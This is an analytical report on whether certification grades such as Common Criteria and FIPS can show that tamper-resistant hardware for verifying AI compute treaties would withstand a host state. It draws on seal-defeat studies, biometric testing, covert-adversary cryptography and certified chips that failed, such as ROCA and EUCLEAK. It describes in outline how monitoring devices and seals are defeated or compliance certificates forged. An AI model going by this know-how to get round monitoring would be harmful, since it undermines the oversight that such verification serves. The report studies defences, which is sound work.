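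Laboratories examine a device's own alarms. The board's list of attacks to consider includes delaying an alarm until it is of no use and flooding the console that receives it. Treaty parties could go further and make tamper evidence one of the protections claimed in the Security Target. An attack would then succeed only if it left no trace that the agreed inspection would find. Its score would represent the effort needed to defeat the device undetected, which is much more useful to know than the effort needed to get in. The score would still not be a probability, and the laboratory would have to decide whether an attack that leaves a visible scratch on one device in five counts as a success.

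### What the seal studies found

Tamper-indicating seals are a clear example of a device that detects an attack without resisting it. Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal, unlike a lock, is meant only to record that someone got in, not to stop or delay them. Anybody can cut off a seal, but it has still worked if an inspector then sees that it is missing or damaged. To defeat a seal, an attacker must open and reclose it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing.

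Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent more than 15 years trying to defeat seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reported that the team had defeated all 94 kinds of seal it studied, most of them in widespread use. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed 198 seals more thoroughly. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) put the total at 244 seals and 393 successful attacks.

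| | 94 seals, all 132 attacks | 244 seals, fastest attack on each |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | mean 4.3 minutes | mean 1.4 minutes, median 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | mean $56 | mean $78, median $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | – | mean 62 cents, median 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | – | mean 2.3 hours, median 12 minutes |

The times in the two columns are not directly comparable, because the later study counts only the fastest attack on each seal. Both columns give times for one well-practiced person, and the team often needed much longer to become proficient at an attack than to think of it. None of the seals, including those in nuclear use, required a high-tech attack. Seal prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but an extra dollar per seal added only 0.3 seconds to the average defeat time.

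On the general Common Criteria table, an attack that an expert (6) can prepare within a week (1), with standard equipment and easy access (1), scores 8 points. That is in the Basic band, and most of these seals would probably rate no higher. For a seal with the median time and repeat cost, one practiced person could open and reseal 10,000 servers in about 120 hours, for about $900 in supplies. That much labor would not stop a state, so the argument that a state could not tamper with a whole data center unnoticed has to rest on the chance that somebody would notice.

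The studies contain much less evidence about that chance. The team counted a seal as defeated when the attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure in actual use. If there was no such procedure, it used the manufacturer's recommendations or, failing that, a procedure it considered typical. But it rarely had the opportunity to test real inspectors:

| Basis for counting the attack as successful | Share of the 393 attacks |
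|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the seal's users or inspectors | 7% |
| Informal tests, in which they also failed to notice | 7% |
| A demonstration convinced them | 22% |
| A briefing convinced them | 30% |
| The team's own judgment, with no users available | 34% |

Only 14 percent of the attacks faced an inspector who had to find them. Johnston and Garcia blame the cost of thorough blind tests, which the organizations that pay for such assessments rarely want to fund. Even this large body of work gives precise figures for how long the attacks took and what they cost, but no rate at which inspectors miss them.

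Johnston and Garcia are clear that such a rate is what matters. They call the defeat of a seal "a matter of degree and of probability", because inspectors sometimes miss a crude attack and sometimes catch a subtle one. As a partial remedy, the team sorts defeats by the most demanding inspection they survive:

| Type | The attack fools an inspector who |
|---|---|
| 1 | follows the usual procedure |
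| 2 | examines the outside unusually carefully |
| 3 | opens the seal and examines it inside and out |
| 4 | uses the best available forensic techniques |

The team placed about 15 percent of 289 defeats, across 198 seal designs, in type 4. It could not think of any technology that would reveal these defeats, though it admits that nobody can prove that none exists. For the rest, the chance of discovery depends on the inspection as much as on the seal, so a treaty that specified the seal but not the inspection procedure would only partly determine that chance.

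Tests with inspectors would tend to make detection seem better than it is, because managers usually send their best people, who know they are being tested and look harder than usual. More suspicious inspectors also raise more false alarms, and for most uses Johnston and Garcia consider a false alarm about as bad as a miss. Between rival states, a false accusation could be worse. An attacker can also set off false alarms on purpose until the people responsible stop responding to them.

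Johnston reports that 60 percent of the attacks have simple and inexpensive countermeasures, usually a change in how people install or inspect the seal, and that another 27 percent have feasible but less simple ones. He also argues for "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information from the start and erase it upon tampering. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, which gives the attacker time to erase that evidence. With an anti-evidence seal, the attacker would have to restore the erased information. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes. A monitoring processor that destroys its signing key when somebody opens it works on the same principle, and both depend on sensors that detect the opening.

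### Measuring both in biometrics

Makers of fingerprint readers and face recognition systems already receive both kinds of figure. In a "presentation attack", an impostor shows the sensor a fake, such as a photograph or a mold of a finger. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines an error rate for each type of fake as the proportion of attempts that the system wrongly accepts. It then defines an error rate "at the given attack potential" as the rate for the most successful fake within a given class of effort. A treaty designer would like a result in this form, an upper limit on the share of attempts that the device misses against attackers of a given strength.

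The standard reports the detection rate for the type of fake a system catches least often, because an average can mislead. In its example, testers present ten types of fake to two systems, 100 times each. One system catches every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, for an average of 90 percent. The other catches 85 percent of each type. The first system has the higher average, but it is worthless once attackers learn about the tenth type. A host state would also look for the one attack that works, so an average over many attacks on a monitoring processor would mislead in the same way.

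The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) turns these definitions into a test. The alliance is an industry group that certifies login technology, and it derives three classes of fake from the Common Criteria factors:

| Class | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Example for faces | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layman | Standard | A printed photograph | 6 |
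| B | Under 7 days | Proficient | Standard or specialized | A paper mask, or a video | 8 |
| C | Over 7 days | Experts | Specialized or bespoke | A silicone mask | none |

It leaves out knowledge of the device and the window of opportunity, on the grounds that anyone can buy the product and study it. The laboratory makes one fake of each type for each of 15 volunteers and presents every fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. A product qualifies for the stricter grades if it accepts at most 7 percent of the attempts for each type, or 10 out of 150. The limit for the other grades is 15 percent, or 22 attempts.

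These figures are rough. If a product accepts a fake in 10 of 150 independent attempts, its true error rate could be as high as about 11 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ten attempts with the same fake are not really independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

The Common Criteria can also accommodate both an error rate and an attack potential score. A standard from ISO/IEC (2020) supplements the general evaluation method for biometric products. Its testing chapter sets minimum test sizes and maximum error rates, and its vulnerability assessment chapter covers the rating of attack potential. Treaty parties who wanted both measures for a monitoring processor would therefore have a precedent.

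Biometric laboratories can measure error rates because each trial is short, leaves the sensor intact and ends in a clear acceptance or refusal. An attempt should last no more than 30 seconds, so all 2,100 need less than 18 hours at the sensor. Tests of seals come close to meeting these conditions. A laboratory could give 15 inspectors a few hundred sealed boxes, some of them opened and resealed, and report the miss rate for each class of attack. Sealed enclosures are harder to test because each trial is likely to ruin one, although manufacturers could lower the cost by supplying enclosures with no accelerator inside.

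Other difficulties would remain even with unlimited enclosures to test. ISO/IEC warns that nobody can assemble a representative set of fakes, that error rates measured with one set of materials do not transfer to the next, and that another laboratory may get different results. A more skilled tester may succeed far more often with the same type of fake. These problems would also apply to attacks on enclosures, with which laboratories have less experience. FIDO's tests also stop below class C, so the scheme produces no error rate for attacks by experts with bespoke equipment and more than a week to prepare. Those are the attacks a treaty designer would most want to know about.

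The biometric figures also don't quite measure what a treaty needs. FIDO Alliance rules count a fake as unsuccessful if the sensor rejects it or fails to respond, even if nobody learns that an attack took place. The alliance allows up to five attempts at remote face verification. A fake that works 7 percent of the time would have about a 30 percent chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts. The attacker can accept the failures because they have no consequences. If each failure alerted somebody who could punish the attacker, trying again would be much less attractive.

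### Adversaries who fear getting caught

Cryptographers have a formal model of attackers in that position. Before 2009, most work on joint computation between distrustful parties assumed that participants were either "semi-honest", following the rules but trying to learn what they can from the messages they receive, or "malicious", willing to do anything. Protecting against malicious participants takes a lot of computation. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Aumann and Lindell considered this realistic in many business, political and diplomatic settings.

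Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy can produce a successful cheat with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheater with probability at least ε × p. A cheater may still succeed, because the definition guarantees only a minimum chance of detection.

One of their protocols shows where such a number can come from. One party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one of them to check that they are correct. Someone who has tampered with a single copy escapes only if it is the one that stays closed, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each bit of input into m random pieces, and the guarantee for the whole is

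ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

With three copies and three pieces, ε is 0.5, and with ten of each it is about 0.9. Within the mathematical model, the guarantee holds for every strategy the cheater could use, including ones nobody has thought of, because the checking party makes the random choice. A laboratory that tests an enclosure with the attacks it knows about cannot offer a comparable guarantee.

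Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies the covert model to agreements between rival states. The draft treats cheating as deterred when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a host state would lose four times as much from exposure as it expects to gain from the violation, any detection probability above 0.25 is enough. Because a covert attacker loses the first time it is detected, while an openly hostile one can keep trying, Cankaya concludes that covert adversaries are far less costly to defend against.

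The design follows the same logic as the scrambled copies. Simple network taps record the traffic of the AI servers and send the inspecting state only hashes, short fingerprints that commit the host state to the data without revealing it. The inspecting state later picks records at random, and the host state must feed the original data into a secure environment that checks what the servers did. If the inspecting state checks 1 percent of the records, and a forbidden job produces 500 records that would not withstand a check, it will pick at least one of them with a probability above 99 percent. This figure follows from the sampling, so no laboratory has to estimate it. But it holds only if the taps recorded the job and the secure environment works properly. A host state that could deceive either one would escape detection however many records the inspecting state picked, so the taps and the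 checking equipment must still be assessed for resistance to tampering.

Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that prove reliable. This weakens the claim that a covert attacker must be lucky every time, since most failures will happen unobserved, during rehearsal. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. That reply, like the formula for combining layers, assumes that the layers share no weakness.

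Exposure also has to be convincing. A record may fail a check because of a violation or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If the host state can plausibly blame a malfunction, the threat of exposure deters less, but an agreement that treated every error as cheating would soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants tests that identify the usual false alarms, and an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the anomaly to error or malice. Cryptographers had a related problem with the original covert model, in which the honest party cannot prove to outsiders that the other cheated. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes this as an obstacle to using the model in many practical settings. Asharov and Orlandi had proposed a remedy in 2012 that gives the honest party a proof any third party can check. Physical evidence of tampering,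 such as scratches on an enclosure, is unlikely to persuade a skeptical government as easily as such a proof would.

The same probability of detection also deters less if the cheater is caught late. In the strongest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker versions to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. Similarly, a host state caught after a forbidden training run would still have the model.

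Cankaya does not expect tamper protection alone to produce the necessary risk of exposure. The paper treats seals and similar devices as a helpful layer, but considers full assurance against a highly capable adversary unlikely in the near future, "if ever". The design therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards of diverse backgrounds would continuously monitor the hardware to track who enters the data center and which devices they touch. A Common Criteria laboratory that entered "none" for the window of opportunity would be taking this monitoring for granted. Treaty parties would have to find out how often such guards and cameras catch an intruder.

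## The state-level attacker and the top of the scale

The general Common Criteria table separates weak attackers from moderate ones fairly finely, but it puts every attack that scores 25 points or more into a single band, Beyond High. Most attacks that only a state would attempt fall in that band, so the grade does little to distinguish the attacks that matter most to treaty designers.

### How soon the scale runs out

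An attack can reach 25 points without a state's resources. Suppose two specialists from different fields (8 points) need three months (10) and a custom-built rig (7) to break a monitoring processor whose design is public and which they can study freely. The attack scores exactly 25, so a device with no easier known weakness passes AVA_VAN level 5. If both specialists work full time, the attack takes six person-months.

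The table's maximum is 57 points, and it adds no points for time beyond six months or for extra people who bring no new field of expertise. An attack that took two specialists seven months and required closely guarded design information, a hundred devices and several custom-built rigs would score 57. An attack that required the same information, devices and kinds of equipment but took 1,000 people three years would also score 57, even though it used 36,000 person-months of work instead of 14.

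The smartcard table stops even earlier, at "over four months". ENISA considers it unlikely that an evaluator will spend more than three months attacking a device, so the longest times are extrapolations. An attack that would take too long to be useful counts as impractical, as does one that uses up too many devices. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit, roughly how long issuers keep a generation of cards before replacing it, but prefers to decide case by case. A treaty might outlast several generations of cards. A copied signing key would remain useful to the host state for as long as the other parties accepted its signatures, so the limit should depend on how often they replace the keys.

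Laboratories rarely recognize the hardest attacks as potential vulnerabilities, and they have little reason to look for them. CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2020) only requires them to report residual vulnerabilities in the band just above the claimed level. That band runs from 20 to 24 points for a device at level 4 and from 25 to 57 for one at level 5. A laboratory that reports a 26-point attack on a level 5 device therefore meets the requirement even if it never considers a 45-point attack.

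### How others describe the attacker

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 describes the strongest attackers in general terms. Certification at the assurance level "high" is meant to minimize the risk of state-of-the-art attacks by actors with significant skills and resources, but the Act does not quantify "significant".

The draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), links the word "significant" to the Common Criteria. It covers chips that protect data against attackers "with significant resources and skills" at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5, so Moderate attack potential is enough to count as significant. Suppose an expert with a €150,000 laser workstation takes six weeks to devise an attack on a chip, and another expert could repeat it within a week. The attack scores 25 on the smartcard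 table, and a chip that this attack defeats can still pass level 4. Many companies could afford such an attack, and the draft's scope does not mention states.

In a 2024 report on preventing the theft of AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the American research institute RAND sorted attackers into categories by "operational capacity." Each category has a matching security level, which is the protection needed to withstand those attackers.

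| Category | Attackers | Security level needed |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professionals | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading cyber powers, in ordinary operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable cyber powers, in top-priority operations | SL5 |

A nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies is developing a standard for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and they can use state infrastructure and access built up over decades.

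ENISA expects a laboratory to spend three person-months testing a new chip at level 5. A thousand people working for three years would put in 12,000 times as much work. That ratio overstates the gap, because an operation of this size would also involve hacking, spying and bribery, and few of its members would work on any one device. But even 1 percent of them would put in 120 times as much work as the laboratory.

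RAND also interviewed 32 experts and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each category is to succeed with each of 38 types of attack. This is closer to the treaty designer's question, but the estimates don't cover whether anyone would notice the attack. Eight types were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so states can probably use some methods that other attackers can't. The estimates are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5. Their views also varied widely on physical access, a category of attack that includes breaking into protected hardware.

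The SL5 draft does not treat a resistance grade as sufficient protection against such attackers. Thiergart and colleagues require at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and they want two in series from different suppliers. They still list as an open question whether several certified encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a state. They also note that makers of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes building whole facilities around SL5, with one-way network links and mathematically verified components.

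Much of this protection would not carry over to a treaty, because it depends on the building's owner wanting to keep attackers out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same five categories to the theft of AI research ideas and concludes that companies may need government help to reach the top two levels. Under a treaty, the government that could provide that help would be the attacker. RAND's estimates mostly concern foreign states that have to work in secret, and RAND warns that defense is significantly harder where intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. A host state attacking a monitoring processor would be in that position, so even OC5 may understate what it can do.

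### A host state and the five factors

A host state might have its own chip engineers, a failure-analysis laboratory, and lawful custody of thousands of monitoring processors. Some factors in the general table would then affect it much more than others.

The state lawfully holds enough devices, so its access would be "unlimited" if it could also study them without risk of detection. It could do that using spares or units supposedly out for repair, unless inspectors tracked every unit from the factory onward. Such tracking is therefore one of the few ways treaty parties could make the access factor count against a host state.

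Knowledge of the device is an obstacle only while the manufacturer can keep its secrets. ENISA expects an audit of the manufacturer's sites before a laboratory classes information as sensitive or critical, but an audit gives little protection if the manufacturer or a supplier is on the host state's territory and has to obey its laws. Employees can also leak secrets. The participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study considered human intelligence, such as recruiting insiders, highly feasible for attackers in all five categories. They were discussing AI research, but chip designs also exist in documents, software and people's heads. If the parties publish the design for everyone to inspect, knowledge of it is no longer an obstacle.

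Expertise and equipment account for 15 of the 33 points in the worked attack, in which specialists cut into a sealed monitoring processor and read out its signing key. This host state already has both. ENISA rates advanced failure-analysis tools as bespoke and notes that only a few experienced people can operate bespoke equipment, but a chip industry employs such people to find defects in its own products. RAND makes a similar point about estimating security by the price of an attack. Someone might put the cost of a new way to break into the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that maintains such capabilities and reuses them pays much less for each additional attack.

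The remaining factor is time, and two months is not long for a state. It can start work when the first units arrive and hold the result until it wants to break the agreement.

### Rescoring the attack

An evaluator can take only some of this into account. The score describes what an attack requires, not what a particular attacker lacks, so the points for expertise and equipment remain even if the state has plenty of both. Stolen documents still count as sensitive, because the laboratory rates how well the manufacturer protects them. But if the design is public and access is unlimited, those two factors fall to zero under the ordinary rules:

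| Factor | Original attack | Public design, unlimited access |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the device | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **33** | **22** |

At 22 points the attack needs only High potential, so the device now fails level 5, although its hardware is the same.

The failing result assumes that the state gets the design without effort. If its engineers had to take units apart to work out the sensor layout, and this added a month, the points for time would rise from 7 to 10. The total would then be 25, and the device would pass.

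The specialized tables lead to a different result:

| Table | Score | Pass mark for level 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 22 | 25 | Fails |
| Smartcards, fewer than 10 practice units | 33 | 31 | Passes |
| Security boxes, more than 10 practice units | 37 to 52 | 35 | Passes |

On the smartcard table, the attack scores 33 points: 17 for identification (5 for time, 7 for expertise and 5 for equipment) and 16 for exploitation. Ten of the exploitation points are for an expert and a custom-built rig, because ENISA assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack. A host state would use the same team and rig for both phases. Without those ten points, the score would be 23, which is only Enhanced-Basic.

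The security-box score depends on practice units. The attack scores 32 before we count them, which is below the pass mark. Practice units without final firmware raise the total to 37, and fully operational ones raise it to 52. The device passes because the attackers need many practice units, although this host state can easily supply them.

European laboratories have to use the specialized tables, so the monitoring processor would keep its top grade in Europe. The other parties could not tell from the grade that the same attack makes the device fail on the general table.

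### Writing the host state into the evaluation

A defender of the method can reply that this is the sponsor's fault. The writer of a protection profile does not have to use a label such as "High", because the Common Criteria Maintenance Board also lets the writer specify individual factors, such as expert attackers with access to specialized equipment. The treaty parties could specify attackers who know the entire design and have unlimited access to as many units as they want.

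This would help because the laboratory could no longer pass a device on the grounds that its design is secret or that the host state's own guards patrol the building. But a level 5 certificate against this host-state attacker would still allow a known attack that takes a well-equipped team of specialists three months. With knowledge and access fixed at zero, an attack can score at most 36: 19 for time, 8 for expertise and 9 for equipment. An attack that needs experts in several fields and several kinds of custom-built equipment scores 24 if it takes two months, so the device fails, but 27 if it takes three, so the device passes.

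The parties might want more than level 5 offers, but it is the standard's highest level. If the hardware must resist attacks that score as high as 36, no level covers that requirement.

The Common Criteria also allow a profile to define requirements outside the standard catalogue, called extended components, so the parties could try to write a higher level themselves. Suppose they demanded resistance to attackers with no limit on time, expertise or equipment. Since no attack could score more than 36, the pass mark would have to be 37, and the device would pass only if the laboratory found no working attack, whatever its score. The value of a pass would then depend on how hard the laboratory had looked, so the parties would have to specify the search, including how many people take part, for how long, with what tools and on how many units.

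### Broken algorithms

A host state might be able to forge certificates without opening the device, because anyone who can break its signature algorithm doesn't need the key. The vulnerability analysis doesn't cover weaknesses in the algorithm. National schemes may add their own guidance on cryptography, and ENISA tells laboratories to consult the certification body when an attack involves it, but the score is still based on the assumption that the mathematics is sound.

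That assumption is now harder to take for granted. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Each company made its discovery independently. The weaknesses are mathematical and, according to the companies, "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. They did not name the algorithms, so we cannot tell whether any certified device relies on one of them for its signatures.

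If one does, its grade was no protection against this kind of attack even on the day it was issued. The attack would also be unusually hard to detect, because it would leave the enclosure untouched, wouldn't trigger the sensors, and would produce forged certificates that pass every check. It could work against every device that uses the same algorithm, whereas someone who cuts into an enclosure to steal an individual key has to start again with the next unit.

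A state could have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027. Verification hardware could use those standards from the start, but if a device's signature algorithm is built into its circuits, the manufacturer can't replace the algorithm with a software update. Treaty parties would need a plan for replacing such devices, and someone other than the evaluation laboratory would have to judge when an algorithm is no longer safe.

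### What AI does to time and expertise

AI can also reduce the time and expertise an attack requires, the two factors that remain when the design is public and access is unlimited. The clearest public example is the attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher supervised the work, mostly by helping to manage the project. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the kind of cryptography HAWK uses.

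The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the estimated work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

A laboratory would not have scored this attack, since it exploits an algorithm, but the general table shows how much the inputs have changed. Sixty hours scores 1 point for time, while anything over six months scores 19. The supervisor might count as proficient (3 points) instead of expert (6). The model's place in the table is less clear. ENISA includes online services under equipment, so $100,000 of computing might count as specialized (4 points). The model would then add about as many points for equipment as it removes for expertise, and the large reduction would be in time.

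AI's effect on the sealed monitoring processor depends on how much of the work is intellectual. If AI shortened the attack from two months to two weeks and made the separate cryptographer unnecessary, the score with a public design and unlimited access would drop from 22 to 15, and the device would fail level 4 as well as level 5. But the HAWK result is not evidence that AI can speed up cutting, probing or building a rig. It is more relevant to attacks on the device's firmware. Anthropic reports that the same model found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries. Those flaws are programming errors, which a laboratory has to look for, unlike weaknesses in an algorithm.

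Evaluation laboratories can also use AI, and they may catch many such flaws before a device goes into service. The table can also account for attacks becoming easier, as it does when someone publishes a ready-made tool. But the laboratories have difficulty getting access to the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI made the December discoveries with models they had not released, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A host state with a frontier AI developer on its territory might be able to use a stronger model than the laboratory had when it graded the device. The state could also test every attack the model suggested on spare units in its custody.

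## How certified devices have held up

Laboratories have graded secure hardware since the 1990s, so we can check whether devices with high grades have survived. Several have not:

| Case | Certificate | How long the flaw went unseen | Cost of the attack | Inside the evaluated scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 coprocessor (2001) | FIPS 140-1 Level 4 | About 3 years | A $995 circuit board and minutes of access | No |
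| Two PIN terminals (2008) | Visa approval, and for one also Common Criteria | – | A paperclip, a needle and some wire | Yes |
| ROCA, in Infineon chips (2017) | EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | About 5 years | At most about $40,000 for a typical key | Yes |
| TPM-Fail, in an STMicroelectronics chip (2019) | EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 | About 1 year | An ordinary computer | Yes |
| EUCLEAK, in Infineon chips (2024) | AVA_VAN level 4 or 5 | 14 years | €10,000 to €40,000 of equipment | Yes |
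| Confidential computing on server processors (2025) | None against physical attack | – | $50 to $1,000 of equipment | No |

A flaw is in scope if it is in a part of the product that the laboratory evaluated and it breaks a protection that the evaluation was supposed to confirm. A plus sign after an EAL means extra requirements.

### Two flaws in the same certified chip

ROCA and EUCLEAK both affected the cryptographic library that Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of secure chips, supplies with its products.

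ROCA was a flaw in how the library generated keys for RSA, a common algorithm for signatures and encryption. Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that anyone with the public half of an affected key could calculate the secret half without touching the device. For a 2048-bit key, the most common size, CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) put the worst case at $40,300 and 17 days on 1,000 rented computers, and the average case at half that.

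The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. University researchers and a small British company found it in January 2017, according to *Public disclosure*, a notice from CRoCS, the Czech research center that led the work. They had no access to the library's code but noticed statistical irregularities in a large number of keys. The title of the chip's Common Criteria certificate lists the library by version number, so it was clearly inside the evaluated scope.

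Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. They found it in 10 of the 41 laptops they examined, in the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that can attest to what software a computer has loaded. They list forged attestations as a possible consequence. If a monitoring processor had a similar flaw, a host state could forge compliance certificates without leaving any physical sign of tampering.

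*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a blog post from the security company RSA, partly defends Infineon by arguing that the mathematical flaw was subtle and only recently discovered. But Infineon's method resembles one that other researchers had published in 2006, which does not have the flaw. The main difference seems to be that the published method picks one value at random, while Infineon's library always used the same value. A laboratory evaluator who compared the two methods might have noticed this, although seeing its consequences took considerable mathematical skill.

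Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, but the Estonian government, which had issued ID cards with affected chips, heard about it only in early September. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident report that went to all EU members in June but named other products, so Estonia did not realize its own cards were vulnerable. More than half of the Estonian citizens' cards that Nemec and colleagues sampled had vulnerable keys.

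EUCLEAK is a flaw in how the same library produces signatures with another common algorithm, ECDSA. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recovered a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts, by measuring electromagnetic signals from its Infineon chip. The measurements took a few minutes and the calculation took about a day, though Roche expects more engineering would cut the calculation to under an hour.

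Roche works for NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips. The project took two years, with long pauses, and Roche gave up on it at one point. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that was probably unnecessary. Since 2010, laboratories had missed the flaw in about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5, even though they could read the library's source code, which Roche could not.

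One Infineon chip, the M7892 B11, had both flaws. It earned five certificates between 2012 and 2020. The last, at EAL6+, came three years after ROCA became public. ROCA was a serious and widely publicized failure in one part of the library, but the evaluators still did not find the flaw in another part.

### Was EUCLEAK too hard for the grade?

EUCLEAK would be compatible with level 5 if it scored at least 31 points on ENISA's smartcard table. A rough score, with generous values for time, expertise and equipment, falls short:

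| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over four months | 6 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Devices needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | About €40,000 | 3 | The same | 4 |
| **Total** | | **14** | | **11** |

The total of 25 is six points below the pass mark. It drops to 19, which is in the Basic band, with the cheaper oscilloscope and a second attacker who is only proficient. By the scheme's own measure, the chip should not have received any of its level 5 ratings.

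Roche says much less about the risk of getting caught. The attacker has to open the YubiKey's plastic case, which takes a few minutes and leaves the device working but visibly damaged. To return it unnoticed, the attacker would have to repackage it, and Roche did not study how well that can be done. Others are interested in repeating the attack. Kondziela (2025) recounts in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the security company NCC Group received a request to duplicate it in late 2024.

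### Failures in modules and payment terminals

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) also showed that attackers could recover secret signing keys from some TPMs, because the time these chips took to sign varied slightly with secret values. Recovering a key from an STMicroelectronics chip took fewer than 40,000 time measurements. The chip had Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates, and the protection profile for TPMs covers timing attacks, so the flaw was within the scope of the Common Criteria evaluation. France's certification body had issued the Common Criteria certificate only the year before. Janovsky and colleagues later found six certificates that matched the vulnerable firmware versions, whereas the original study had identified one.

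A product can also fail because its developer combines certified parts badly. The Athena IDProtect smartcard, certified under both systems, leaked its keys in a similar way. Its certified cryptographic library had both secure functions and fast ones without protection against power analysis, and the developer had probably used the fast ones by mistake. A monitoring unit would combine many components, so certifying each one would not rule out this kind of mistake.

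Payment terminals are the clearest example of tamper protection that failed. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two popular models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, and found that criminals could record customers' card details and PINs. Both had Visa's approval, and the Ingenico had also undergone Common Criteria evaluation, according to the researchers' summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. An attack that should have cost $25,000 needed only "a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire" and some creativity, according to the researchers, quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*.

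The terminals were meant to protect PINs from tampering, yet the attack required only basic technical skills. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009) attributes this to flaws in both the design of the terminals and the process that certified them as secure.

### Attacks outside the scope

The IBM 4758, a coprocessor that banks used to protect their keys, had a FIPS 140-1 Level 4 certificate, the highest rating under the predecessor of FIPS 140-2. In 2001, Bond and Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys without touching the enclosure, using commands that the device's banking software accepted from authorized users. Collecting the data took minutes, and a $995 circuit board completed the calculation within days.

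The certificate covered the hardware and its start-up software but not the banking software, so the grade was accurate even though the bank's keys were still at risk. The same could happen to a monitoring processor. If its enclosure had a Level 4 certificate but nobody had evaluated the software that decides which workloads comply, a host state might get the device to sign a false certificate without opening the enclosure.

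In September and October 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD server processors, which are supposed to keep data secret even from whoever runs the server. Battering RAM required about $50 of equipment, and WireTap and TEE.fail each required less than $1,000. The TEE.fail researchers used stolen attestation keys to make an AI workload on an NVIDIA GPU appear protected when it was not, which is close to what a host state would want to do under a treaty.

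None of these cases showed a grade to be wrong. Intel and AMD replied that their features were not designed to resist this kind of physical attack, and NVIDIA had not claimed that its accelerators could withstand sophisticated tampering.

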